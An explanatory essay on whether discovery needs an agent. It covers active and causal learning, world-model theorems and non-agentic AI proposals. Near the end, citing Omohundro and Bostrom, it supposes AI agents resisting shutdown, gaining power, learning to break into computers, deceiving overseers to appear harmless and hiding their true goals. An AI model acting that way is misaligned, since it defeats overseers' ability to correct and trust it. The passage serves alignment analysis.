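# Does discovery need an agent? Agency, new understanding and the non-agentic routes to it

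## The question and the terms it uses

Discovery means gaining understanding that a mind did not have before, such as a concept, a method or a theory. The most familiar discoverers are people, who have aims, act on the world and decide what to investigate. AI alignment, the field that studies how to build capable AI systems whose effects people can determine, has taken up the question of whether a discoverer has to be like that. In a March 2023 essay, the alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen suggested that some kinds of new understanding might require agency, or that agency might at least be the easiest way to get them. His example was truth. Many creatures and machines register particular facts, but he asked what sort of entity discovers truth in general, as a topic to investigate and have ideas about.

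He suspected that discovery needs an agent, because an agent free to explore any domain will find the ideas that help with almost any goal. He then asked in brackets, "What non-agent ways could there be?", but did not answer. The conjecture is one entry in a list of reasons why a mind that discovers a great deal is also likely to have large effects on the world, and he hedged most of the list with "might" and "maybe".

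### Why alignment researchers ask

Benson-Tilsen says people want advanced AI in order to understand things that nobody yet understands. He grants that this could be wrong, and that solving some large combinatorial problem, such as designing a protein by raw search against an explicit criterion, might be enough to bring humanity through the most dangerous period of AI development. But the plans he can point to all seem to depend on understanding that people lack.

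The trouble is that new understanding may come with agency. In *Ah Motiva 2* (2025), Benson-Tilsen describes the starting point of alignment as the problem of making a highly capable mind whose ultimate effects depend on the judgement of its human operators. A system that understands things its operators do not is already hard to oversee, since they cannot follow a plan built from concepts they lack. If the system also has goals of its own, it will use the new understanding to pursue them. Anyone who wants only the understanding would therefore like to get it without the goals. Researchers at the AI safety organisation LawZero are working on the premise that this is possible. In *The Scientist AI* (2026), Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues maintain that understanding of any depth can be separated from preferences about how the world unfolds. If Benson-Tilsen's suspicion is right, a system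 built on that principle will be unable to reach some understanding, or will need a great deal of effort to reach it.

In *Possibilizing vs actualizing*, a few months earlier, Benson-Tilsen had tried out a distinction between making something possible and doing it, which offers one hope of keeping discovery and agency apart. A speed cuber studies the scrambled Rubik's cube and works out the turns in her head before picking it up and turning the faces. Whoever thinks of chromatic dispersion, the colour-dependent bending of light that blurs an image, makes better lenses possible without grinding one. If a machine could stop at the working out, people could decide what to do with the result. Benson-Tilsen finds the distinction intuitive, partly because making things possible seems safer, but he gives many reasons to doubt it. Much understanding comes through experiments, and running an experiment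 is already doing something. A hammer makes a house possible, but somebody still has to forge the hammer. His most promising repair is to treat the distinction as a matter of degree, in which making something possible reduces the remaining work for many different goals, while doing something reduces it for only a few. That would put most discovery towards the safer end, though the discoverer might still have acted on the world.

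### Structure, novelty and possession

Benson-Tilsen uses *structure* to mean whatever a mind has when it understands something. His examples include concepts, skills, proofs, heuristics and memories, but also values, goals and drives, so the term does not by itself separate understanding from wanting. *Novelty* is structure that is new to a given mind, and *creativity* is a mind's own process of producing it. A mind can gain much novelty without much creativity, since most learning consists largely of copying from other minds. A mind can also encounter novelty without acquiring it, as when someone who knows nothing of gears or the gas laws watches a car speed past.

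In a 2022 essay, written before the question of 2023, he had already described evolution and automated proof search as "creative non-minds". This is a large concession, because if natural selection produces new structure, then at least one non-agentic route exists. He wrote that such processes lack the context in which the structures are fully themselves. For example, natural selection produced lenses many times, but it cannot apply the principle of the lens to making telescopes, as people who understood refraction could.

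A mind *possesses* an element of structure to the extent that it can do the tasks which that element makes possible in some mind. In the 2023 essay, Benson-Tilsen describes gaining possession as making structure usable for purposes beyond its first use. Possession does not require an explicit theory, since people know how to walk without knowing how they do it. But holding the information is not enough. His example, in *Does novel understanding imply novel agency values*, is a computer that runs a three-dimensional simulation of a coffee cup. The simulation is knowledge of a kind, but without further work it does not connect to any ability to pick the cup up, discuss it or learn more about it. A mind can also possess structure by proxy, as a householder who knows nothing about pipes does by hiring a plumber.

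A discovery involves producing the structure and coming to possess it, and the same party need not do both. A process without goals might produce a design or a proof that people then use. Even if possession requires an agent, discovery could still happen this way, provided that the people can follow what they receive.

How much they can follow depends partly on the kind of novelty. In *Endo dia para and ecto systemic novelty*, Benson-Tilsen separates novelty that fits into a mind as it stands from novelty that changes how the mind works throughout. He calls the first kind endosystemic. Examples are a new word in a language and a new function in a computer program. The second kind, diasystemic novelty, consists of many shifts in things the mind already had, which together form a pattern of their own. Examples are a change in a language's grammar and the move in mathematics from describing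 an equation in words to writing x² − x + 1 = 0. Anything written in the symbols could also be put in words, but a mathematician who has the symbols handles every equation differently.

Benson-Tilsen does not draw sharp lines between these. Quantum mechanics is a stock example of a revolution in thought, but he suspects that most people who learn it keep it separate from Newtonian mechanics and their everyday sense of how objects move, and go on using all three. His extreme example of novelty that a mind barely integrates is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every possible computer program as a hypothesis and weighs each by its simplicity and its fit with the data. It can come across any predictor, but all it does with a new one is adjust that predictor's weight.

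The suspicion that discovery needs an agent applies mainly to new understanding that affects the whole mind. A machine can add entries to a dictionary without having goals. But a mind that really adopts the idea of truth in general changes how it treats all of its beliefs, and it is harder to see what would lead a process with no purposes to make such a broad change.

Structure can be new to one mind or new to all of humanity. A child who learns to count gains structure that is new only to the child. A language model may write at length about truth, but it learned from text by people who already had the idea. Its fluency is therefore evidence about learning, and little evidence about how a mind could arrive at the idea if no one had it. Structure that is new to humanity is not necessarily deep. Benson-Tilsen imagines a mind that knows about an obscure species of grass unknown to any human,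 and remarks that it just doesn't matter much. An intermediate case is structure whose parts people have written down but never put together. He thinks an agent might become extremely powerful merely by gathering, integrating and applying what humanity has already made explicit.

### Agency as a matter of degree

No definition of agency is generally accepted. *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Agency* has no opening chapter on what agency is, because its editor doubts that anyone could state the concept in a straightforward and uncontroversial way. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, identifies one source of the difficulty. Philosophers have mostly taken human intentional action as their model, which makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler forms of agency. Formal definitions broad enough to cover every form can include too much. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm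 a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, review the definitions in use and note that some count thermostats and even soap bubbles as agents.

A definition of agency is useful here only if it leaves both answers possible, and a very broad or very narrow one does not. If a soap bubble is an agent, then natural selection is surely one too, and every discovery has an agent behind it. Gardner and Baulin reserve the word "agential" for systems that produce and maintain themselves, which at present arguably means only living organisms. By that standard, every AI system is a non-agent, and a single machine discovery would answer Benson-Tilsen.

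Fornasiere and colleagues treat agency as depending on three components, each of which a system can have in varying degrees.

*Affordances* are the actions available to a system. A weighing scale can only display weights, a chess-playing robot can move pieces, and a language model with internet access can send emails and run code.

*Goal-directedness* is the capacity to prefer some outcomes in the environment to others, all else being equal, and to favour behaviour that brings them about. Fornasiere and colleagues count a chess engine as goal-directed, since it prefers winning to losing, but not a classifier whose training rewards it only for giving high probability to the correct label. The classifier would have a preference if its designers counted errors on one label double with nothing in the data to justify it. On their view, a model that has learned only to predict human text has no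 goals as a predictor, though further training or the software around it can easily give it some.

*Intelligence* is the efficient acquisition and use of abilities such as learning, memory and inference.

A system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three. This account is useful here because it separates intelligence from goals, so one can sensibly ask for a system with a great deal of intelligence and very little in the way of goals.

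Benson-Tilsen uses the terms more loosely. In *Does novel understanding imply novel agency values*, he associates "mind" with concepts, investigation and truth, and "agency" with coherent action, strategy and making things happen, but he adds that mind comes from agency and that the essay does not distinguish the two carefully. He uses "values" even more broadly, for something like any control that parts of a mind exert on the mind or on the world. A thermostat exerts control in this sense, although he would say that it has values only at a stretch. This looseness is deliberate and may be a good way to look for better concepts, but it is a poor way to test the claim about discovery, because if understanding takes a mind and minds come from agency, then discovery needs agency by definition.

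This report therefore follows LawZero's account closely, but counts only goals about the world. The chess engine's preference is about positions on a board, and a mathematics program's would be about proofs. Neither program needs a preference about anything outside the computer. *Agency* here means the degree to which a system has goals about the world, the means to act on it, and the intelligence to use those means to pursue its goals. A *non-agentic route* to discovery is a process that yields new structure without a discoverer that has goals about the world, though people with goals may still use the result.

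### Five things a discoverer might do

Much of the disagreement over whether discovery needs agency comes from running together several activities that often go by that name. A discoverer might do any of the following:

1. Choose its data, as a biologist does who decides which pond to sample.
2. Search against a criterion, which means producing candidates, scoring them and keeping the better ones.
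3. Choose its questions.
4. Hold goals about the world.
5. Revise its own methods, including the standards by which it judges an answer.

Choosing questions is the activity people seem least ready to hand over. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in 2026 that research taste, including the choice of which problems matter, remains a human advantage "for now" (quoted in *An incommensurability benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum).

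The table applies the list to six cases. The theorem enumerator is a program that applies the rules of a formal system to its axioms in a fixed order and prints every consequence. AlphaZero is the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. The text predictor is a language model trained only to continue human writing.

| | Chooses its data | Searches against a criterion | Chooses its questions | Holds goals about the world | Revises its methods |
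|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | No | Only at a stretch | No |
| Theorem enumerator | No | No | No | No | No |
| Natural selection | No | In effect | No | No | In part |
| AlphaZero | Yes, by self-play | Yes | No | No, only about the game | In part |
| Text predictor | No | In training | No | No, but it can imitate those who do | No |
| Human scientist | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

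Some of these entries are debatable. Natural selection has no explicit criterion, but differences in reproduction serve as one. It also occasionally changes its own workings, as when the shift from asexual to sexual reproduction altered how later variation arose. *Endo dia para and ecto systemic novelty* uses that shift as an analogy for novelty that runs through a whole system. AlphaZero's play improves enormously, but its learning algorithm stays as its designers wrote it. The text predictor is the hardest to classify. The training procedure searches for settings that lower its prediction error, and the finished model does not search in that sense. But the people whose writing it continues have goals, and so, as Fornasiere and colleagues note, text sampled from it often looks like the work of an agent.

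The table still shows that goals alone don't produce discoveries. The thermostat comes nearer to having a goal about the world than the theorem enumerator does, but it discovers nothing. The enumerator does none of the five, yet it will eventually print any theorem its axioms imply. Showing that hard discoveries need a search also wouldn't show that they need goals about the world, because AlphaZero searches and has no goal outside its game.

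In the table, only the human scientist chooses questions or clearly has goals about the world, so the six cases cannot show whether something could choose questions without having such goals. Curiosity is the obvious candidate. In *Ah Motiva 2*, Benson-Tilsen describes it as pointing from within a mind towards structure that the mind has not yet encountered or does not understand. Someone who is curious about ants holds her current ideas about them provisionally, because her curiosity may lead her to revise them. Such a drive concerns what the mind understands, and on its face it need not favour one state of the world over another. It might not stay that way in a powerful system, since curious people tend to act on the world to study it, for example by digging up ants.

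### How strong a claim?

"Discovery needs an agent" can mean at least three things, and the evidence that would settle them differs.

The claim that discovery needs an agent can mean that agency is *logically required*, so that no process without it could ever yield the understanding in question. A single counterexample, however wasteful, refutes this, and one is easy to build for anything that fits into a finite text. A program that prints every string of letters and spaces in order of length will eventually print the best short statement about truth that anyone could write. This is not much of a discovery. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27¹⁰⁰ strings of one hundred characters, or about 10¹⁴³, and a machine that had printed a billion billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have printed fewer than 10³⁶. The program also does nothing to distinguish the good string from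 the rest. The logical claim therefore fails for the production of a text. It remains open for possession, where the claim is that only an agent could put the idea to new uses, because printing a text does not show that a non-agent could do so.

A more modest claim is that agency is *required given feasible resources*. Non-agentic processes could get there, but all of them would take more computation, data or time than is available. The string printer illustrates this claim. Natural selection is a better test, since it produced remarkable structure, but it took billions of years and a whole planet. The claim depends on the resources available and the methods known at the time, so it can be true in one decade and false in the next. Benson-Tilsen's sentence moves straight from "required" to "easiest" and omits this possibility, which probably matters most to anyone building a system.

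In the weakest version of the claim, agency is *merely the easiest route* to discovery. Human history fits this version well, since the deep ideas people can name came from people, who do all five things on the list. But history cannot support a much stronger claim, because for most of it nothing else was in a position to try. The stronger versions imply the weaker ones, but not the reverse. If no non-agentic process could reach an idea at all, then none could reach it easily. However, evidence that agents reach an idea first does not show that nothing else would reach it.

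If discovery requires agency, logically or because every other route would take too many resources, people who want new understanding must either accept an agent and try to make it safe or go without. If agency is only the easiest route, they can choose another, but they need to know how much harder it is and whether their competitors will choose it too.

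## What can be learned from records, from questions and from experiments

In passive learning, somebody or something else fixes the records before the learner gets them. If a passive learner cannot learn some important structure, then some discoveries require choosing questions or running experiments, which seem to be things that agents do. So we need to know exactly what a passive learner cannot learn, and whether learning it requires an agent.

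### What a chosen question saves

In the simplest case, choosing which tests to run only saves money. Suppose a material breaks above a certain load, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the task is to locate that breaking load to within one part in a million. A passive learner gets the results of tests at random loads, so it knows only that the breaking load lies between the highest load the material withstood and the lowest that broke it. After n random tests that gap is typically around 1/n, so the learner needs about a million tests. A learner that can choose will test the middle of the scale, then the middle of whichever half must contain the breaking load, and keep halving the gap. Twenty tests narrow it to one part in 1,048,576. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) states that, in general, reaching an error of ε in this problem takes at least on the order of 1/ε random labels (here, test results),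 but only about log(1/ε) chosen ones. If tests are cheap enough to run a million at random, the learner doesn't need to choose them.

The gap can be much worse. A finite automaton is a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time, moving between a fixed number of internal states. It accepts or rejects the string according to the state in which it ends. For example, an automaton with two states can accept exactly those strings of 0s and 1s that contain an even number of 1s. The learner must work out a hidden automaton from whether it accepts or rejects particular strings.

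Angluin (1987), in *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples*, showed that a learner can identify an unknown finite automaton exactly and efficiently if it may ask two kinds of question. It can submit any string and learn whether the machine accepts it. It can also propose a whole automaton, and a teacher either confirms the proposal or supplies a string that it classifies wrongly. Her algorithm, L∗, relies on the fact that two beginnings of a string lead to the same state if, whatever ending is added to both, the machine accepts both or rejects both. The learner tries out endings, groups the beginnings that behave alike into states, and proposes the resulting machine. Every counterexample adds at least one state to the next proposal, so a machine with n states takes at most n proposals. Engineers now use the algorithm widely, including to design and verify systems (Fisman,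 *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages*).

Without the questions, the same task is probably infeasible. Kearns and Valiant (1994), in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, explain why using public-key encryption, in which anyone can encode a message but only the holder of a secret key can decode one. An eavesdropper can therefore encode messages of her own and collect as many pairs of coded and plain text as she likes. Each pair is an example of the decoding rule, which is simple enough for a small circuit to apply. If she could learn the rule from these examples, the code would be insecure. Kearns and Valiant built learning problems for automata out of such codes, so an efficient method of learning automata from random examples could break the widely used RSA cipher, even if its predictions were only slightly better than guessing and whatever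 form its hypotheses took.

Their result assumes that these codes are hard to break, which nobody has proved. It also concerns the worst case, so many particular automata may be easy to learn from ordinary examples. But it is a stronger kind of limit than the one on the threshold. More data will not help, because the examples may already determine the answer, and the difficulty is in computing it from them. Here a learner has to choose questions to find the answer with a feasible amount of computation.

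However, some of L∗'s power comes from the teacher. Consider a machine that accepts a single string of twenty 0s and 1s, like a combination lock. A learner that could only submit strings might have to try more than a million, whereas a teacher who rejects its first proposal has to give it the combination as a counterexample. *Learning Regular Languages from Counterexamples* reports that proposals alone are not enough either. No such teacher is available to confirm theories about nature. The usual substitute is to test a theory on random cases, which can show that it is rarely wrong on cases of that sort but not that it is right. Under similar assumptions, Angluin and Kharitonov show in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* that for some richer classes, including logical formulas and combinations of several automata, no efficient method can predict the verdicts even if it can submit its own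 strings.

### Seeing and setting

Some questions about causes cannot be answered from records alone, however many the learner has and however fast it computes. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, gives the example of a shop. Its sales data can show that people who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss, but not what would happen if the shop doubled the price, because customers would react to the change.

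In a smaller example, two lights, X and Y, are each on half the time and agree 80% of the time. So both are on in 40% of the records, both are off in another 40%, and each of the two mismatches makes up 10%. X might control Y, with a fault that makes Y do the opposite one time in five. Y might control X in the same way, or a hidden switch might control both. All three arrangements can produce exactly the same records. Their results differ only when somebody forces a light on, which disconnects that light from whatever normally controls it.

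| Arrangement | Y is on, among records where X is on | Y is on, after someone sets X on | X is on, after someone sets Y on |
|---|---|---|---|
| X controls Y | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Y controls X | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Hidden switch controls both | 80% | 50% | 50% |

A few dozen trials on each light would usually be enough to answer the question, but a billion more records of the lights without intervention would not help.

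Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, distinguish three layers of questions, which correspond roughly to seeing, doing and imagining what would have happened otherwise. They proved the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that, for almost every system of causes, complete information at one layer leaves questions at the next layer undecided. "Almost every" means that exceptions exist, but a system picked at random has zero probability of being one. According to Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, the step from seeing to doing has no exceptions unless one adds assumptions.

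Records can be badly misleading as well as incomplete. In an invented example from Bareinboim and colleagues, the survival rate is 43 percentage points higher among patients who take a drug than among those who do not. Yet only 25% would survive if officials gave the drug to everyone, compared with 40% if nobody took it. The drug looks effective in the records because the doctors are skilled at picking the patients who benefit.

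The amount of information missing from records can also grow quickly with the size of the system. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs systems of n variables in which a description of fixed length is enough to answer every question about what an observer would see, but answering questions about interventions takes on the order of n² bits. A predictor could therefore be perfect on records from such a system and still lack nearly all the information it would need to predict the effects of an action. The paper designs these systems as worst cases, and the gap may be smaller in ordinary ones.

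### Records that contain experiments

The theorem applies to records of a system left to itself, together with no further assumptions. Much real learning from records escapes it.

Researchers usually rely on assumptions to infer causes from records. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, describe the whole field as requiring assumptions beyond those of ordinary statistical analysis. For instance, if X always changes before Y, then Y does not control X, though a hidden switch might still control both. Bareinboim and colleagues show how a partly known diagram of what affects what can sometimes let researchers work out the effect of an action from observations alone, though the knowledge in the diagram must come from somewhere.

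Records from several environments can also help. Suppose that in a second building Y is on 90% of the time. If Y controls X there in the same way as before, X will be on 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). A learner that finds this figure, with the link from Y to X unchanged, has evidence that Y is in control. If X controlled Y instead, both the frequency of X and the way Y responds to it must have changed between buildings, by just the amounts that would make Y appear to control X. The learner still has to assume that such coincidences are rare, but it doesn't have to switch any lights itself, because whatever made the second building different served as the intervention.

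The largest exception is that people write down their experiments. Anyone with the full transcript of a run of L∗ can rebuild the automaton without submitting any strings, and anyone with a table of what happened when an engineer switched X on can tell which light is in control. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that experimental data in a scientific paper are still experimental for someone who only reads the paper. The same holds for a language model trained on that paper. So the common argument that language models cannot learn about causes because they learn passively overlooks the experiments recorded in their training data.

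Lampinen and colleagues also tested whether a passive learner could learn to experiment. They generated systems of five variables, A to E, with new causal links in every episode. An expert program set each variable in turn, observed the effects, and then took the best action for raising a target variable. The learner was trained only to imitate records of the expert, in which D never affected E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the learner act in systems where D was the main influence on E. It found the link and used it to earn close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had given the highest value or relying on correlations.

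In a harder version, a cue marked five of ten variables as relevant. The learner came to experiment on exactly those five, even when the marked combination had never appeared in its training. The researchers also tested a language model with 70 billion parameters, trained only to predict text. They gave it four worked examples of a puzzle in which one hidden feature of an object (colour, shape or texture) earns the reward. The model could apply the strategy to a feature that had never been the correct one in the examples, but only when the examples included explanations or reasoning.

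These were tiny systems with clean variables, and Lampinen and colleagues expect active training to give more robust strategies. *The Causal Description Gap* cites benchmarks on which language models' causal reasoning remains uneven, which suggests that the ability has not become dependable since. The experiment is also consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem. The learner acquired the *method* from records, but it had to intervene to discover how a new system worked, and in a follow-up test watching was not enough. Other people's experiments may be enough to learn structure that is new only to the learner, but when causal structure is new to humanity, someone or something generally has to do the experiment, unless an equivalent occurs naturally.

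### Agents need models, but models need not be agents

Some recent theorems connect agency and understanding more directly, but they are easy to overinterpret. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that a decision-maker must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it can keep choosing well under a large enough range of interventions on that environment. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all received some treatment, and who must make good decisions at once, without trial and error. To extract the model from the decisions, they mix different interventions in varying proportions and note the proportion at which the preferred decision changes. Enough of these switching points reveal the causes and their strengths.

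Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result for agents that pursue goals with several steps. A world model here is an approximation of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Roughly, one offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals, such as making a machine succeed at most k times in a run of attempts or more than k times, and sees which it goes for. The value of k at which it switches shows how likely the machine is to succeed. If the agent can handle goals of up to n steps, and falls short of the best possible success rate by at most a fraction δ, the error in the recovered probability is at most

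√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If an event has an even chance (P = 0.5), an agent that does at least 80% as well as possible on 51-step goals lets us estimate that probability to within about 0.11. With 5,001-step goals, the error falls to about 0.011. An agent that looks only one step ahead need not contain a model. The original proof assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of it.

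So if a sufficiently capable agent exists, it has learned how its environment behaves. This gives some support to the idea that agents make good discoverers, but it does not show that everything that has learned how its environment behaves is an agent.

The theorems help to show why the converse fails. Planning takes a model and a goal and produces behaviour. Richens and Everitt prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions for *any* given objective over the variables it covers, but someone has to supply the objective. A health ministry and a bioterrorist could use the same model of an epidemic, so the model alone does not determine which outcome to pursue. Richens and colleagues accordingly describe passive oracles, which some researchers propose as a safer alternative to agents, as essentially world models. A model does make an agent easier to build, since much of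 the remaining work is adding a goal and a planner.

Engineers already build world models and agents separately. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists predictive models, video generators and learned simulators among the things called world models, although some newer systems also predict actions, which makes the distinction less clear. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a language model that simulates the environments other AI agents work in, and tests it both as a separate simulator and as part of the agent.

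The theorems have two further limits that matter for discovery. First, finding a model encoded in an agent's behaviour does not show that the agent uses it for anything else, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge, so it does not establish possession. Second, an agent can be competent at pursuing goals without having every kind of causal knowledge. Richens and colleagues describe an agent that pursues goals perfectly well in a world with two linked variables without having to know which drives the other, because either answer fits everything it needs for planning. So being an agent would not by itself solve the puzzle of the two lights.

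### Experimenting without goals about the world

Setting a light and looking does solve the puzzle. This requires affordances, since something has to be able to work the switch, but the procedure can be fixed: turn X on, record Y, turn Y on, record X. Halving an interval is just as mechanical. L∗ adapts each question to earlier answers by a rule that never changes. The first phase in the main experiment of Lampinen and colleagues was little more than a set sequence of actions. None of these procedures has goals about the world in the sense that matters here. Repeated halving is not directed towards a high threshold or a low one, and the switching routine would run in the same way whichever light turned out to be in control. Somebody presumably wrote each procedure for a purpose, but the procedure itself need not contain that purpose.

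Goals can make causes harder to identify. The invented drug looked beneficial in the records because doctors with good aims had chosen who got it. A randomised trial replaces their choice with something like a coin toss. The agents in the experiments of Richens and colleagues also learned from records of random actions. Random actions are wasteful, but they reveal causes because they aren't chosen for a purpose.

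Choosing queries can be indispensable, and for learning about causes so can intervening, but neither requires a discoverer that has a preference about how the world should be. The harder problem for a fixed procedure is the number of possible experiments. Setting 1,000 variables one at a time takes 1,000 experiments. If the effects depend on combinations, there are 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. Lampinen and colleagues gave their learner a cue that marked the relevant variables, but a scientist on a new problem has to decide what is relevant without one. A program could rank experiments by the expected information from each, without preferring that the world be one way or another. It could then find out how the variables it was given affect one another, but someone would have to supply them first. Before anyone had the concept of a gene, no experiment could have had "gene" as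 one of its settings, and none of these results bears on whether it takes an agent to come up with such a concept.

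## The argument that agents find what is widely useful

Benson-Tilsen has a reason for expecting new concepts from an agent in particular. He gives it in a few sentences of *The fraught voyage of aligned novelty* (2023), and it rests on five premises:

1. An agent that is free to explore any domain meets many kinds of problem.
2. Some structure helps with most of those problems, whatever the agent's goals.
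3. The agent finds this structure and keeps it.
4. Structure that serves many different goals also serves human ones.
5. The agent and people both want the structure in a form that they can use again for other purposes.

Counting, for example, helps a shepherd, a banker and a general, so one would expect agents with very different goals to learn to count. Structure that helps with many different goals, as counting does, is *convergently useful*.

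If all five premises are true, an agent left to explore will produce understanding that people can use. The argument doesn't rule out other routes, and Benson-Tilsen concludes only that agents are "at least one way" to get such structure. He does not compare agents with other routes, so even if the premises are true, the argument doesn't establish the weakest of the three claims about agency, though it could form half of a case for it. The premises also need some qualification.

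### How far an agent explores

An agent that is free to explore still needs a reason to do so, and one reply is that the world provides it. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that maximising reward is enough to produce knowledge, perception, language and generalisation. Two of them later restated the idea: David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward). In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) write that a simple goal in a complex environment may take many different skills to achieve. A robot rewarded only for delivering parcels across a real city would have to read street signs, judge traffic and get past doormen. It would learn very little from the same reward if it ran on a fixed track in a warehouse.

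Even in a rich environment, an agent may discover only what is useful for its own tasks. Suppose it can solve each problem with a special trick that takes an hour to find, or it can spend 100 hours developing a general method that then takes six minutes per problem. The method saves 54 minutes each time, so developing it saves time overall only if the agent will meet at least 112 such problems. An agent that plans well and expects only 50 will use the tricks.

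Agents with open-ended, long-lasting goals expect the most problems, so they have the most reason to develop general methods. They are also the agents that worry alignment researchers most. But whether general methods are worth developing depends only on how many problems there are, not on where they come from, and a designer can give a program a great many varied problems. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language, was trained this way and needed no goal outside mathematics. According to Silver and Sutton, it started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker.

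What helps an agent also depends on its affordances. In *Ah Motiva 2*, Benson-Tilsen considers reaching for some blueberries. If his hands were tiny or had extra fingers, the brain circuits that control them would be different, and so would the deeper circuits that coordinate looking and picking. But if the hands were about as versatile as his own, he would learn to use them to refer to blueberries about as well. The concept of a blueberry therefore depends much less on the particular body than the routines do. This suggests a rough test of whether a structure is convergently useful, which is whether an agent with different hands would still develop it.

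The test is harder to pass when the affordances differ greatly. For a program that could copy itself a thousand times in a second, methods for dividing work among identical copies would be useful for nearly any goal. People cannot copy themselves and would have little use for those methods. Whether something is useful for nearly any goal therefore depends on the agent's abilities, and an artificial agent's abilities may be quite unlike ours.

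### What a predictor gains from recurring structure

Predictors also benefit from recurring structure, although what helps with prediction does not always help with control. For example, suppose a cellar floods whenever it rains heavily, which happens on one day in ten, and its drain valve has always been shut. A barometer upstairs falls before 90% of the days with heavy rain and before 10% of the other days.

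| What somebody does | Chance of a flood |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| Reads the barometer and finds that it has fallen | 50% |
| Reads the barometer and finds that it has not fallen | About 1% |
| Pushes the barometer's needle up by hand | 10% |
| Opens the drain valve | 0% |

The barometer is useful to a predictor that learns from this cellar's records, but the valve is no use to it because the valve's position never changed. Anyone who wants a dry cellar needs the valve, and the barometer can at most help them decide when to open it.

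Suppose the predictor is given records from ten thousand cellars of different sizes, some with open valves and some with shut ones. It could memorise separate figures for each cellar, but it would then do badly on a new one. In every cellar, the water rises by whatever flows in minus whatever drains out. Somebody trying to keep a cellar dry would need the same rule. The variety in the data pushes the predictor towards this rule, much as a variety of problems might push an agent towards it. The predictor could still go wrong if, say, owners in wet districts open their valves more often and the records leave out the rainfall.

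An agent still has one advantage, because it can ignore whatever makes no difference to its goals. A predictor has to model whatever affects its score, including things nobody cares about, such as the spelling habits of the clerk who kept the records. With limited computation, an agent may therefore reach a useful concept sooner, which would support the claim that agency is the easiest route to discovery. If modelling irrelevant detail used up all the computation available to a predictor, that would support the stronger claim that discovery requires agency given feasible resources.

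### What serves almost any goal

The most dangerous step in the argument is from "useful for many goals" to "useful for people". In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and improve their own abilities. Even a machine built only to play chess would have a reason to resist being switched off, since it cannot win games while off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) under the name *instrumental convergence*. He argued that some intermediate aims make success more likely for a wide range of final goals, so many kinds of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His list includes better cognition and better technology as well as survival and resources.

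This partly supports Benson-Tilsen's argument. If clearer thinking and better tools serve almost any goal, agents have a standing reason to make discoveries. But gaining power also serves almost any goal, and so does deception whenever people would stop the agent if they knew what it was doing. An agent that looks for whatever is widely useful will also learn how to break into computers and appear harmless.

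People could use that knowledge too, since those who defend computers need to know how others break into them. So structure that serves many goals probably serves people *if they have it*, but they may be worse off because the agent has it. Counting is different, because the shepherd loses little when the banker learns to count.

We also can't learn much about an agent's goals from its discoveries. Benson-Tilsen points out that an agent's ultimate goals may be easy to hide behind convergent subgoals. An agent that intended to help people and one that intended to replace them might both begin by learning physics and earning money.

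He describes gaining possession of new structure as a goal the agent shares with people. But the agent's goal is to be able to reuse the structure itself, whereas people want that ability for themselves. His own example shows that the first goal can be met without the second. An outsider who listens to set theorists can tell that they are thinking about something, but cannot check their reasoning or work out what follows from it. The theorists possess the structure in a thoroughly reusable form, but the outsider gets nothing from it unless they teach her or use it on her behalf. If an agent uses the structure on people's behalf, they have to trust the agent's goals.

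Silver and Sutton expect this to become harder. They say that AlphaProof proves theorems quite differently from human mathematicians, and that moving away from human data may make future systems harder to interpret. But they also report that AlphaZero discovered new strategies that changed how people play chess and Go. AlphaZero was not trying to share anything, but people could study its moves on a board they already understood, and they turned those moves into advice for other games. So people can understand and use a discovery without sharing any goal with the discoverer, at least where its results are easy to inspect.

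### Does a problem need someone who has it?

Benson-Tilsen tentatively connects his argument to the physicist David Deutsch's idea that creativity is what happens when a mind solves problems. He adds that it is agents that have problems. This hints at a much stronger argument. If discovering means solving problems, and only agents have problems, then discovery logically requires an agent.

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch treats a problem as a conflict between ideas, such as between a theory and an observation or between two theories. People solve it by guessing at new explanations and criticising them. Some explanations also solve problems other than the one that prompted them, and Deutsch calls this their *reach*. For example, the tilt of the Earth's axis explains why summers are warm, why the sun does not set at midsummer near the poles, and why other tilted planets have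 seasons.

Deutsch holds that the content of an explanation determines its reach, or how widely it applies, whatever its author had in mind. A discoverer who worked on only one narrow puzzle could therefore find something that applies almost everywhere, so broad exploration is less important than Benson-Tilsen's argument suggests.

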